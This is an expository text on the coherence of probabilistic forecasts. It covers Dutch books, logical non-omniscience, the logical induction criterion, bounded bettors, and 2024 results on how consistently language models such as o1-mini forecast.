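The log-market score and the profit per unit staked are both zero only for a forecaster who never contradicts herself. That is a fair standard for fourteen questions about one stock's return, but not for every possible question, because some contradictions take years of mathematics to find and others may take more computing than anyone has.

### A bettor with a proof

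*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. Someone who hasn't computed the digit should say there is about a 10% chance that it is a 7. But the digit is fixed, so a bettor who has computed it can make a sure profit on a ticket that is priced at 0.10 and pays 1 if the digit is a 7. The bettor buys the ticket if the digit is a 7 and sells it otherwise. Only the correct price, 0 or 1, avoids a sure loss.

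A mathematician who gives a conjecture an 80% chance is sure to lose money to a colleague who has a proof and bets on the conjecture at those odds. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with the general point that a bettor can guarantee a profit by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. A reasoner must therefore be logically omniscient to be safe from every bettor.

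Yet 10% is a sensible answer, because a person who gave it for a thousand remote digits would be well calibrated. Someone who guessed 0% or 100% to look coherent would sometimes lose the full price of a ticket.

How much logic the reasoner must know depends on which version of the probability axioms she has to satisfy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the axiom that assigns some truths a probability of 1 may cover only the truths of propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not"), all logical truths, or all necessary truths. The narrowest version allows 10% for the digit, because propositional logic alone doesn't determine what it is.

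### Possibilities not yet ruled out

In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967, online 2012), the philosopher Ian Hacking quotes the statistician Leonard Savage's objection that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory of personal probability, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking proposed judging people's coherence by the possibilities they have not yet ruled out, and requiring certainty about a logical truth only from someone who knows that it is one.

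In de Finetti's theorem, this changes the list of atoms. Before a person computes the digit, her list has ten atoms, one for each possible value, and a price of 10% on each is coherent. A bettor's profit counts as sure only if it is positive in every atom on the person's list. Once she computes the digit, nine atoms drop off and she must change her prices to stay coherent.

The proposal can count too many forecasts as coherent. If a model hasn't ruled out that the Democrat and the Republican both win, then 60% for each is coherent, with a 20% chance that both win and a 40% chance for each alone. A reasoner who has ruled out nothing is coherent whatever prices she states. One could require her to rule out whatever follows in a single easy step from what she knows. But a long proof is a chain of easy steps, so applying that requirement repeatedly would again demand logical omniscience.

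Garrabrant and colleagues object instead that relaxing the rules until someone has a proof doesn't determine which probabilities to hold in the meantime. On the ten-atom list, 91% for a 7 and 1% for each other digit is just as coherent as 10% for each. A good reasoner would notice that about a tenth of the known digits are 7s and give 7 about 10%.

Language models pose a further problem because a researcher can't see what a model has ruled out. The researcher could ask the model whether both candidates can win. If it answers no but still gives each a 60% chance, it has failed to apply a rule it can state, which is worse than lacking the rule. But the answer, like the forecasts, depends on how the researcher elicits it.

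### The cost of checking

The standard is hard to meet even when restricted to propositional logic. A set of *n* yes-or-no events can have up to $2^n$ atoms, which is about a trillion for 40 events. For 300 events, there can be more atoms than particles in the observable universe, so nobody could write down the linear program for the profit per unit staked.

A clever method might avoid listing the atoms, but probably not in every case, because the general problem is NP-complete. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved this in 1988, in a result that Dragonevskiy cites. Their problem, which they called probabilistic satisfiability, starts with events that are combinations of basic facts, each event with a stated probability, and asks whether any single probability distribution fits them all.

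If every stated probability is 100%, checking coherence means deciding whether all the statements can be true together, for example whether a school can timetable all its classes with the rooms and teachers it has. This is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. No known method solves every case in a time that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists think none exists, though nobody has proved it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them.

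Anyone given a solution to such a problem can check it quickly. If 300 prices are coherent, a list of at most 301 atoms and their weights is enough to prove it, because any weighted average of points in *n* dimensions can be written using at most *n* + 1 of them. Nobody knows an equally short way to prove incoherence in general. A bettor might hold a set of bets that wins in every atom and be unable to show that it does. Small books are an exception, because a book on four questions has at most sixteen outcomes to check.

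The theorem therefore means that nobody can expect to check every large set of logically connected answers for every contradiction, and a search that finds none may have missed some. Some large sets are still easy to check. Andrews and Sarkar's biggest panel has 248 events but only 256 atoms, so a linear program handles it easily.

A limited reasoner can still be coherent. Suppose a forecaster writes down 1,000 imagined futures, keeps the list, and answers every question with the share of those futures in which the event happens. All her answers come from one probability distribution, so no bettor of any size can make a Dutch book against her. Dragonevskiy concludes from the theorem that a limited agent can be coherent only up to some level, but this forecaster is a counterexample. Producing coherent answers can take little computation, even though checking somebody else's answers is hard.

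The difficulty returns when the imagined futures must obey complicated constraints, since finding even one valid timetable, for example, may be hard. It also returns when the forecaster must match probabilities she has already announced. Mathematical statements are harder still, because no program can decide for every statement of arithmetic whether it has a proof.

### Bettors limited to a few questions

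Hacking weakened the logic the reasoner has to know. One can also weaken the bettor, as Garrabrant and colleagues do by limiting its computing time over an endless sequence of trades. Dragonevskiy instead limits a book to at most *k* questions.

For a fixed group size *k*, the search is manageable. The table shows how many groups a bettor must examine in a set of 100 questions, and which contradictions the bettor can detect at each size.

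| Questions in one book | Contradictions that first become visible | Groups among 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Negation, paraphrase, consequence | 4,950 |
| 3 | AND, OR, BUT | 161,700 |
| 4 | AND-OR | 3,921,225 |
| 6 | The three-company case below | 1,192,052,400 |

Groups of ten would already number about 17 trillion, so in practice *k* has to be small.

Some contradictions allow no small Dutch book, as with the three election candidates at 50% each, whose forecasts passed every pairwise check. Suppose a model gives each of three companies, A, B and C, a 50% chance of going bankrupt this year, and gives each pair a 0% chance of both going bankrupt. Its answers about any two companies are coherent, because they imply that exactly one of the two will go bankrupt. A bettor who can only bet on questions about two of the three therefore finds no Dutch book.

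The three pairs formed from A, B and C can't each contain exactly one failure. If A fails, B must survive, so C must fail, and then A and C have both failed. If A survives, B and C must both fail, which gives that pair two failures.

A bettor who can use all six questions sells one sixth of a ticket on each company, collecting 0.25 in total, and buys one sixth of a ticket on each pair at a price of 0.

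| Bankruptcies | Paid out on companies | Received on pairs | Bettor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/12 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The sure profit is 1/12, or about 0.083 per unit staked. No other book on these questions guarantees more, because lowering each company to 5/12 and raising each pair to 1/12 makes the answers coherent. (They then describe one bankruptcy with probability 3/4 and two with probability 1/4, spread evenly over the companies.)

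The bettor needs all six tickets to guarantee a profit, because the answers to any five of the questions are coherent.

A bettor limited to any fixed number of tickets can miss the incoherence in a longer loop of claims. Suppose a model is certain that the first of ten statements has the same truth value as the second, the second the same as the third, and so on up to the tenth, but is also certain that the first and the tenth differ. Any nine of these ten claims can be true together, but not all ten. A bettor who sells the model a ticket on every claim collects 10 and pays out at most 9, a sure profit of at least 0.1 per ticket. A bettor limited to nine tickets cannot make a sure profit.

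### The ladder and its relaxations

Dragonevskiy orders these bettors by the number of questions, *k*, that each may use. A bettor limited to *k* questions can make a profit equal to the largest adjustment that any permitted group of that size needs to become coherent. This follows from applying the equality of profit and adjustment to each group separately. The profit cannot fall as *k* rises, since a bettor who may use more questions may still use fewer. Dragonevskiy treats this ordering as a scale of how well a model understands its vocabulary, and he trains models against bettors limited to few questions.

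The prices that a limited bettor can't exploit have fewer conditions to satisfy than coherent prices, so they form a larger set that contains the coherent ones. In optimisation, a larger and simpler set that stands in for a difficult one is called a relaxation, and Sherali and Adams published a well-known sequence of relaxations in 1990. Its second level requires a small table of probabilities for every pair of basic events, and the tables must agree wherever they overlap. The three bankruptcy tables meet this requirement because they all give each company a 50% chance of bankruptcy. The third level requires one table for all three companies, and no such table fits the three pair tables. Dragonevskiy claims credit only for matching the levels to bettors, not for the geometry.

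Dragonevskiy's bettors may only combine questions that fit a listed rule of inference, so the top rung of the ladder amounts to full coherence only if the rules permit every combination. Limiting the number of questions also does not stop a bettor from profiting from what the forecaster doesn't know. The digit of π is a single question, and a bettor on the lowest rung who knows that it is a 7 still wins 0.90. Checking small groups of questions is fast only if someone can list the possible outcomes of each group, which Dragonevskiy ensures by generating his questions from templates.

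Being nearly coherent at each small step still gives some protection over a long argument. Dragonevskiy extends a classical result of the logician Ernest Adams, in which the doubts about the premises add up to a limit on the doubt about the conclusion. Suppose each step of an argument uses the previous conclusion and *m* side premises, each with a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$, and the reasoner's price for a conclusion is never more than $\delta$ below what the premises require. Then after *n* steps,

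$$1 - q_n \le (1 - q_0) + n(m\epsilon + \delta),$$

where $q_0$ is the probability of the starting claim and $q_n$ that of the final one. With a starting claim at 95%, ten steps, one side premise at 99% in each step, and a slack of 0.01, the conclusion must get at least 75%. After 48 steps the guarantee is empty.

Dragonevskiy adds that a reasoner who is overconfident in a derived conclusion offers the bettor a sure profit. This doesn't follow from the inequality, which only sets a lower bound on the conclusion's probability. A person can coherently give 60% to each premise and 99% to the conclusion, which may well be true for other reasons.

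### The value of getting closer

A forecaster who cannot reach perfect coherence can still benefit from a partial improvement. *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (De Bona and Staffel, 2017) shows that if she moves her forecasts in a straight line part of the way to the nearest coherent set of probabilities, they become both less incoherent and more accurate, however the events turn out.

Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* (2022), gives the example of Joshua, who assigns a coin a 20% chance of heads and a 20% chance of tails. A bettor can make a sure profit of 0.30 per unit staked against him, and his Brier score is 0.34 however the coin lands. The nearest coherent forecast is 50% for each, which scores 0.25. If he moves only halfway there, to 35% for each, the sure profit falls to 0.15 and his Brier score to 0.2725, which is three quarters of the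 possible improvement in the score. In general, moving a fraction $\lambda$ of the way to the nearest coherent forecast gives at least $\lambda(2-\lambda)$ of the guaranteed improvement in the Brier score.

The result holds when the accuracy score adds up over questions, varies continuously, rewards honest probabilities, and is convex, meaning that the average of two forecasts never scores worse than the average of their two scores. The Brier score meets these conditions, as does the logarithmic score for forecasts strictly between 0% and 100%. "Nearest" must also be defined by the distance that corresponds to the accuracy score, which is ordinary distance for the Brier score and the distance underlying the log-market score for the logarithmic score.

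The guarantee can fail when the distance doesn't match the accuracy measure. Suppose a model gives an event 50%, its negation 70%, and an unrelated event 50%. If distance is measured by the profit per unit staked, one of the nearest coherent sets of forecasts is 40%, 60% and 60%, since no forecast changes by more than 10 percentage points. But the unrelated forecast didn't need to change, and if that event doesn't happen, the new forecasts are less accurate overall. De Bona and Staffel suggest using such conflicts as arguments against particular measures of incoherence or accuracy.

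They later showed that a forecaster can follow one path that makes her both more accurate and less vulnerable to Dutch books. When profit is measured per unit staked, moving a fraction $\lambda$ of the way in a straight line towards any coherent point leaves at most $1-\lambda$ of the original sure profit. The forecaster can therefore choose a target that guarantees greater accuracy, and the sure profit will fall as well. This guarantee covers only moves of this kind, so a forecaster who is less incoherent than another may still be less accurate.

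A limited reasoner may be unable to find the nearest coherent point, because doing so is at least as hard as deciding whether her answers are already coherent. Dragonevskiy extends a 2009 theorem of Predd and colleagues to show that the reasoner can instead move to the nearest point of any larger convex set that contains the coherent points, such as the set of forecasts that a bettor limited to three questions can't exploit. This still improves her Brier score in every possible outcome, because the corners representing those outcomes also lie in the larger set. The same argument works for Hacking's longer list of atoms, provided that she hasn't ruled out anything that can really happen.

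The nearest coherent forecast may not be the best correction. In Konek's example, Joshua knows that the coin lands heads 20% of the time, so he should keep his 20% for heads and raise tails to 80%, rather than move to the nearest coherent forecast of 50% each. Both corrections remove the Dutch book, but the first has an expected Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the second.

Moving to 50% can also lead to a worse decision. Joshua must choose between a bet that pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and one that loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. With heads at 20%, he rightly picks the second, which is worth 4.6 on average against 3.8 for the first. As his probability of heads rises toward 50%, he switches to the worse bet once it passes one third, even though the sure profit a bettor could make against him keeps falling. If he goes by his probability of tails instead, he picks the worse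 bet at both 20% and 50%.

Konek concludes that the size of the sure loss is a poor measure of how well probabilities guide action. He would measure practical value, like accuracy, with proper scoring rules. He proves that if the two rules are similar enough, some move towards coherence is guaranteed to improve both accuracy and practical value.

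## Logical induction: no efficient bettor gains without limit

A reasoner with limited computing time can't be safe from every bettor, but she may be safe from bettors whose computing time is also limited. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) make this idea precise with the logical induction criterion. A reasoner meets it if no such bettor, trading with her forever, can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss.

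### Prices, proofs and plausible worlds

Each day, a hypothetical reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence of mathematics, such as "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". She must buy or sell any number of tickets at those prices, but she may revise every price the next day.

Meanwhile, a slow and reliable process, which Garrabrant and colleagues call the deductive process, proves theorems and adds them to a list. In their standard example, the list on day *n* contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most *n* characters. The reasoner can read the list, but a good reasoner will often guess a result long before it appears there.

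A world here is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. A world is plausible on day *n* if it respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything on the list so far. Plausible worlds play the role that atoms play in de Finetti's theorem, and some are ruled out as proofs arrive. On the first day, 1 + 1 = 2 may still be false in some plausible worlds.

The bettor, or trader in the paper, sees all the prices up to and including today's and places orders. It must work out its orders for day *n* in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as $n^2$ or $n^{10}$. If it buys $b_i(\phi)$ tickets on sentence $\phi$ on day *i* at the price $P_i(\phi)$, its net worth on day *n* in world *W* is

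$$\sum_{i\le n}\ \sum_{\phi} b_i(\phi)\,\bigl(W(\phi)-P_i(\phi)\bigr),$$

where $W(\phi)$ is 1 if the sentence is true in that world and 0 if it is false. This is the bettor's profit from de Finetti's theorem, added up over the days. The bettor exploits the reasoner if its net worth has a lower limit but no upper limit, across all days and all the worlds plausible on each day.

For example, suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 every day, and the proof reaches the list on day 10. A bettor who buys one ticket a day has spent 4.50 by day 9, and would lose all of it in a world where the sentence is false. On day 10 those worlds stop being plausible, and the bettor's net worth is 5 in every remaining world. It rises by 0.50 every day after that, so the bettor exploits the reasoner.

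The lower limit excludes reckless strategies, such as doubling the stake after every loss. A gambler who does this eventually wins, and she can repeat it as often as she likes, but a long losing streak can first put her any amount in debt.

A bettor can profit from tickets that never pay out. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of two sentences that can't be proved, although "at least one of them is true" can be. A bettor buys ten tickets on one sentence at 0.20 and ten on the other at 0.30, for 5 in total. Once the proof that at least one is true arrives, the tickets are together worth at least 10 in every plausible world, so the bettor is at least 5 ahead even though neither sentence will ever reach the list.

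### A bettor who punishes a lasting contradiction

Let *A* be the sentence about the 87,653rd digit, and suppose that the reasoner's prices for *A* and "not *A*" total more than 1.10 every day. A bettor who knows nothing about π can sell one ticket on each every day. Exactly one of the two tickets pays 1 in every plausible world, because plausible worlds respect "not", so the bettor gains at least 0.10 a day and is never behind. Its gains have no limit, so the reasoner fails the criterion.

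The number of tickets the bettor sells must vary continuously with the prices, so the bettor can't jump from selling none to selling one when their total reaches 1.10. Instead, it can sell nothing up to a total of 1.05, one ticket on each sentence from 1.10 upwards, and a proportionate fraction in between. The table shows this bettor trading against a reasoner who corrects herself.

| Day | Price of *A* | Price of "not *A*" | Total | Tickets sold on each | Bettor's gain so far |
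|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 1.15 | 1 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 1.12 | 1 | 0.270 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 1.08 | 0.6 | 0.318 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 1.01 | 0 | 0.318 |

If the total stays below 1.05 from then on, the bettor's gain stays at 0.318. Because the gain is bounded, the bettor doesn't exploit her. The same would be true if the contradiction had lasted a million days and the bettor had sold a million tickets on each, because the gain would be enormous but still bounded.

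The contradiction does count against her if it keeps returning, even if only once every thousand days, or if it fades too slowly. Suppose the total is 1 + 0.1/*n* on day *n*, so it is 1.10 on day 1 and 1.05 on day 2. A bettor who sells one ticket on each sentence every day gains 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), a sum that grows without limit, although it takes 12,367 days to reach 1. Because these bets carry no risk, a bettor can also sell more tickets each day and so gain without limit from contradictions that fade faster.

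### Coherence in the limit

The other theorems in *Logical Induction* follow the same pattern. If a reasoner had some lasting fault, an efficient bettor could exploit it, so a reasoner who meets the criterion doesn't have the fault.

Her price for every sentence must eventually settle. If a price kept falling below 0.40 and rising above 0.60 forever, a bettor could buy a ticket at each low and sell it at the next high, gaining at least 0.20 per round. The bettor would never hold more than one ticket, so its possible loss would be limited.

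The prices she settles on must be coherent. The bettor above shows this for negations, and similar bettors exploit theorems priced below 1 and mutually exclusive sentences whose prices don't sum to the price of their disjunction.

A sentence's price can't settle at 1 unless the sentence can be proved, or at 0 unless it can be refuted. Suppose the price of a sentence that can't be refuted falls towards 0. A bettor spends 0.50 when the price drops below 1/2, another 0.25 when it drops below 1/4, and so on, getting at least one ticket each time. It spends at most 1 in total but accumulates tickets without limit, and there is always a plausible world in which they all pay. This is not a Dutch book, because the bettor loses its money if the sentence is false. Exploitation therefore covers more than sure profits, because it requires unlimited gains only in *some* plausible world.

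### Prices that run ahead of proof

Being right in the limit is a weak requirement by itself. A reasoner could price every sentence at 0 until the deductive process proved it, then raise the price to 1. She would eventually be right about every provable sentence, but her prices would add nothing to the list of sentences already proved. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore put more weight on how early a reasoner's prices become reasonable.

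Their example is a computer program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. Anyone can prove a single case by running the program on that input, but each run takes much longer than the one before. Let sentence *n* state that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input *n*. This sentence is easy to write down even when running the program would take centuries.

Suppose that on day *n* the reasoner's price for sentence *n* keeps dropping below 0.90. A bettor can buy one ticket, wait for the proof, collect 1, and then buy another, gaining more than 0.10 each time and never risking more than 0.90. To avoid this, the reasoner's day-*n* price for sentence *n* must approach 1 as *n* grows, however late the proofs come, so she has to learn the pattern from the cases already proved. Garrabrant and colleagues compare her to G. H. Hardy, who could reasonably come to trust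 Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough others.

The same argument covers relations between sentences. On each input, the program outputs exactly one of the three numbers, so the total of her day-*n* prices for the three possible outputs must approach 1 as *n* grows, even if she has no idea which is right. In another example, exactly three sentences in every group of seven are true, so her seven prices must eventually total about 3. This is the part of the theory closest to consistency checks on forecasts, because it requires consistent answers to new questions before anyone knows the outcomes.

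Where no efficient bettor can find a pattern, the reasoner must set her prices by frequency. If remote digits of π are unpredictable in this sense, her prices for "this digit is a 7" must approach 10%. If she kept pricing such sentences at 91%, she would steadily lose money to a bettor who sold them, since only about a tenth would pay out. Like Hacking's proposal, the criterion allows her to price any one digit at 91%, but not to keep doing so.

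### Calibration and its limits

A reasoner who meets the criterion is also calibrated in the long run, provided that the proportion of sentences that turn out true at each price settles down. Among the sentences she prices at about 80% on the day she first considers them, for example, that proportion must settle at about 80%. If it settled at 60%, a bettor could sell her tickets on these sentences at 0.80 each and pay out 0.60 on average.

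If calibration is the only test, a reasoner can cheat, for example by giving 80% to some statements it knows to be true to raise the share of true statements in its 80% group. This doesn't work under logical induction, because a bettor can bet solely on any group of statements it can identify efficiently.

The qualification about settling down is necessary because a reasoner who makes no mistakes can still look badly calibrated on most days. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list of sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where each block is entirely true or entirely false depending on whether some remote digit of π is even. A sensible reasoner prices every sentence at 50%. But if a block of a billion is true, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true, and if the next block is false, that share falls to 10% or less. The theorem guarantees only that the average gap between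 the prices and the outcomes keeps returning towards zero.

The guarantee is stronger when she gets feedback. If a polynomial-time program can settle each sentence in a group before she has to price the next one, the average gap converges to zero. Daily weather forecasts resemble this case, but a forecaster could be badly off on a whole set of questions that all resolve in 2028 because she would have no chance to learn from one before pricing the next.

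### Building such a reasoner

Garrabrant and colleagues give a four-part algorithm and prove that it meets the criterion. Each day, the algorithm works out how all the bettors would bet as a group, then sets prices at which the group can't gain.

1. *List the bettors.* The list contains every pair of a computer program and a polynomial. On day *n* the algorithm runs the program for as many steps as the polynomial allows, and if the program hasn't produced valid orders by then, it bets nothing. Every polynomial-time bettor appears somewhere on the list, and nobody has to work out in advance which programs are fast.
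2. *Give them budgets.* For each bettor and each whole number *b*, the algorithm makes a copy whose orders it scales down so that the copy can't lose more than *b* in any plausible world.
3. *Pool them.* The copy of bettor *k* with budget *b* gets the weight $2^{-k-b}$. The weighted budgets add up to 2, so the pool can't lose more than 2. If any single bettor could exploit the prices, the pool could too, because it receives a fixed share of that bettor's gains. Only the first *n* bettors take part on day *n*, which keeps the calculation finite.
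4. *Find the prices.* Start with any prices, raise the price of each sentence that the pool would buy, and lower the price of each one it would sell, without going above 1 or below 0. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices stays the same under this adjustment. At those prices the pool buys only at a price of 1 and sells only at a price of 0, so it can't gain in any world.

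The exact prices may not be fractions, so the algorithm searches through fractions until it finds prices at which the pool gains at most $2^{-n}$ on day *n*. After any number of days, these gains add up to less than 1. The pool therefore never exploits the reasoner, and neither does any bettor in it.

Brouwer's theorem applies only to continuous adjustments, so orders have to vary continuously with prices. Discontinuous orders cause a problem with a sentence such as "the price of this sentence on day *n* is below 0.50". A bettor that bought at any price below 0.50 and sold at any price from 0.50 upwards would trade at every price. A bettor whose orders change gradually stops trading at some price, and Garrabrant and colleagues show that the reasoner's price for such sentences approaches 0.50.

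The algorithm is too slow to be practical. It searches for prices by brute force, and to enforce the budgets it must go through the possible truth values of all the sentences that each bettor has traded. Garrabrant and colleagues give no overall running time, because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists the bettors and the fractions.

A better algorithm also could not come with a general estimate of how long its prices take to become accurate. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence, the times after which the price must stay above 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on if the sentence is provable. Anyone could then decide whether a sentence is provable by searching for a proof while watching the price. If there is no proof, the price settles below 1, so it eventually misses one of these deadlines, which shows that the sentence is not provable. But no program can decide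 provability for every sentence of arithmetic, so no such estimate can exist.

### Objections

*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, still presents logical induction as one way to assign probabilities to unproved statements. The main objections concern what we can learn from it about an actual reasoner.

The criterion's most serious limitation for testing language models comes from a theorem in *Logical Induction*. If two price histories differ on only finitely many days, either both meet the criterion or neither does. A reasoner who meets it could set all her prices on day 23 to 0 and still meet it.

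No finite test can show whether a language model meets the criterion, because the same answers could begin a price history that meets it or one that fails it. For example, every probability the model has ever given could fill the first million days of a history. If the algorithm's own prices fill the remaining days, the history meets the criterion. If every sentence costs 0.50 on all remaining days, the history fails, because a bettor can keep buying "1 + 1 = 2" and gain without limit.

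A model that always gave the same answers would fail the criterion for an uninteresting reason. If it prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.999, a bettor gains 0.001 a day without limit. If it sensibly gives 10% to each possible value of a remote digit of π, it starts losing money once that digit is proved. The criterion is meant for reasoners who keep learning, but the weights of a released model usually stay fixed.

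A defender can reply that all theories about limits have this feature. A polynomial-time bound also implies nothing about how long a program takes on any particular input, yet computer scientists find such bounds useful. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. No computer can carry out Solomonoff's theory, but its basic idea of consulting many experts and giving more weight to simple and accurate ones is now common in machine learning. This is a good defence of the theory, but it doesn't help someone who has to score a model this year.

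*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) objects that the theory sets no upper bounds on what a limited reasoner can do and gives no usable estimates of how much computation the reasoner needs for a task. The argument about proofs rules out a single, completely general estimate, but not estimates for narrower kinds of question, which would be more useful.

The class of bettors is also a choice. Garrabrant and colleagues use polynomial time partly for mathematical convenience, and say that stricter limits, such as a number of steps proportional to $n^2$, would give a "dumber" reasoner who runs faster. Every reasoner meets the criterion if the class contains only bettors who never trade, and no computable reasoner meets it if the class contains every bettor that a computer could simulate. One such bettor runs the reasoner's own program to find her price for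 "the price of this sentence on day *n* is below 0.50", then buys if the price is below 0.50 and sells if it isn't. It wins at least 0.50 each time, and it can limit its risk by waiting until each sentence is proved or disproved before it bets again. The reasoner can meet the criterion only if she has more computing time than the bettors, as she does in the construction.

Finally, the algorithm doesn't allocate computation to particular questions, so someone who wants a probability for Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) can't direct it towards that question. In their shorter 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues add that how it updates its probabilities is not very transparent.

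The theory could apply beyond mathematics, because it only needs sentences that can be true or false and a process that reveals facts about them over time. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest the pixels of a webcam image as an alternative subject. For forecasts, the news could serve as the deductive process.

### Judging choices instead of prices

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, keep the idea of efficient competitors but drop the market. Their reasoner faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, she picks an option, states the reward she expects, and receives a reward between 0 and 1.

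She has to meet two requirements. First, in the long run, the rewards she expects must not exceed the rewards she gets, on average. She could meet this requirement alone just by choosing badly and expecting little. The second concerns simple rules that recommend an option and promise a reward. If a rule keeps promising more than she expects, she has to keep trying its recommendations. She may keep rejecting it only if the rewards in these trials fall short of its promises by a total that grows without limit.

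Suppose that in each round she can take a sure 0.40 or a ticket that pays a remote binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. One rule always recommends the sure amount and promises 0.40. Following it does pay 0.40, so she must come to expect at least that much. Another rule always recommends the ticket and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable to her, the ticket pays 0.50 on average, which is more than promised, so she must come to expect at least 0.49. Rules that promise 0.499 and 0.4999 raise this minimum towards 0.50. Since she can't keep expecting more than she gets, she must earn about 0.50 on average, which requires taking the ticket almost every time.

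She also avoids Dutch books in the limit. If every round includes an option that guarantees at least a certain amount, she learns to earn at least that much on average, and turning down a losing set of bets is such an option.

The theory shares the main weaknesses of logical induction. It concerns behavior in the limit, so early mistakes don't count. The researcher also has to choose the class of rules, which could be all efficient programs or, in one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, all three-layer neural networks. They acknowledge that the theory can't determine the right odds for a bet on Goldbach's conjecture, and that no theory could.

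The two theories penalise different things. Oesterheld and colleagues judge a reasoner by her rewards, so one who says 50% for an event and 60% for its negation still meets their requirements if she always chooses well. Logical induction is therefore the better model for testing stated probabilities. The later theory fits systems that act, since it counts a contradiction only when it leads to worse choices.

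### What a finite test can borrow

A finite test can't show whether a model meets the criterion, but it can use the bettor with a limited budget. The profit scores described earlier allow only bets that win in every possible outcome. A logical-induction bettor may also use past outcomes. For example, it could sell tickets at 0.80 after finding that the model's 80% forecasts come true only 60% of the time. Its total profit can therefore reflect both contradictions and poor calibration.

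Unlike sure profits, some of these gains could be luck. To guard against this, the bettor can start with 1 and never risk more than it has. If every forecast is the true probability given everything known when the bettor places its bet, the bettor has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so reaching 20 is good evidence against the forecasts.

The researcher can also use such a pool. Picking the most successful of 50 bettors afterwards would exaggerate the evidence, since that bettor may just have been lucky. If each bettor starts with 1/50, so that the pool starts at 1, and the researcher looks only at the total, the 1-in-20 limit still holds. The drawback is that a single successful bettor has to multiply its share by 1,000 to bring the pool to 20 by itself. The researcher should choose the bettors in advance and publish the list with their computing time, because the result holds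 only for those bettors.

Researchers could also borrow the test of whether prices reflect patterns before proofs are found. They can write statements about the outputs of programs that are easy to describe but slow to run, and ask a model for probabilities without letting it run the programs. The probabilities for a program's possible outputs should total 100%, and they should reflect any pattern in the earlier cases included in the prompt. The researchers can then run the programs to check the answers, without having to wait as they would for questions about 2028.

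Tracking the bettor's gains over time is useful only if the model can learn between rounds. A model with fixed weights that answers each question in a new session will, on average, lose as much to a given contradiction in round 1,000 as in round 1. Tracking the gains therefore adds no information about its contradictions beyond the average loss per round, which the profit scores already measure. Gains that level off would be informative for a model that receives the outcomes of earlier questions, or for successive versions of one model.

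## What models have scored, and whether the score tracks accuracy

In late 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini was among the best reasoning models available, and it contradicted itself on more than half of the negation and paraphrase pairs that Paleka and colleagues gave it. They compared fifteen forecasters, built from eight language models with or without an instruction to reason before answering. Each forecaster answered 200 tuples of questions per check from forecasting websites and 300 per check from the news, except o1-preview, which got only 50 per check because it was so expensive. The base questions had already resolved, so the researchers could also compute Brier scores and test whether more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

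| Check | o1-mini's failures, websites | o1-mini's failures, news | Correlation with Brier score, websites | Correlation with Brier score, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| AND | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| OR | 48% | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| AND-OR | 65% | 57% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| BUT | 60% | 63% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
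| Conditional | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | 30% | 54% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All checks together | | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A failure is a log-market score of 0.01 or more. The correlations are between forecasters' average log-market scores and their Brier scores. Lower is better on both, so a positive correlation means more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate.

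Many of o1-mini's failures were large. Its average score on negation pairs was 0.07 for the website questions and 0.08 for the news questions. For comparison, a model that gives an event 50% and its negation 75% scores 0.069. The failure rates are for old models, but the correlations still matter because they are the original evidence for using consistency as a stand-in for accuracy on questions about 2028.

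### How much the 2024 correlations show

The 0.92 correlation for the conditional check is the largest of forty (ten checks, two sets of questions, and the log-market and frequentist scores), so it probably slightly overstates how well the check tracks accuracy. But the relationship isn't due to chance, because the conditional and double conditional checks had correlations of at least 0.69 on both sets of questions and with both scores. The results for negation were much less consistent. On the news questions, forecasters with fewer negation errors were slightly less accurate.

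Hedging could explain part of this. A forecaster who stays close to 50% rarely contradicts herself on negation, but her Brier score is close to 0.25. The three checks that a forecaster would fail by always answering 50% (BUT, conditional and double conditional) had the highest correlations with accuracy on the news questions. On the website questions, BUT's correlation with accuracy was only 0.20, so hedging is at most a partial explanation.

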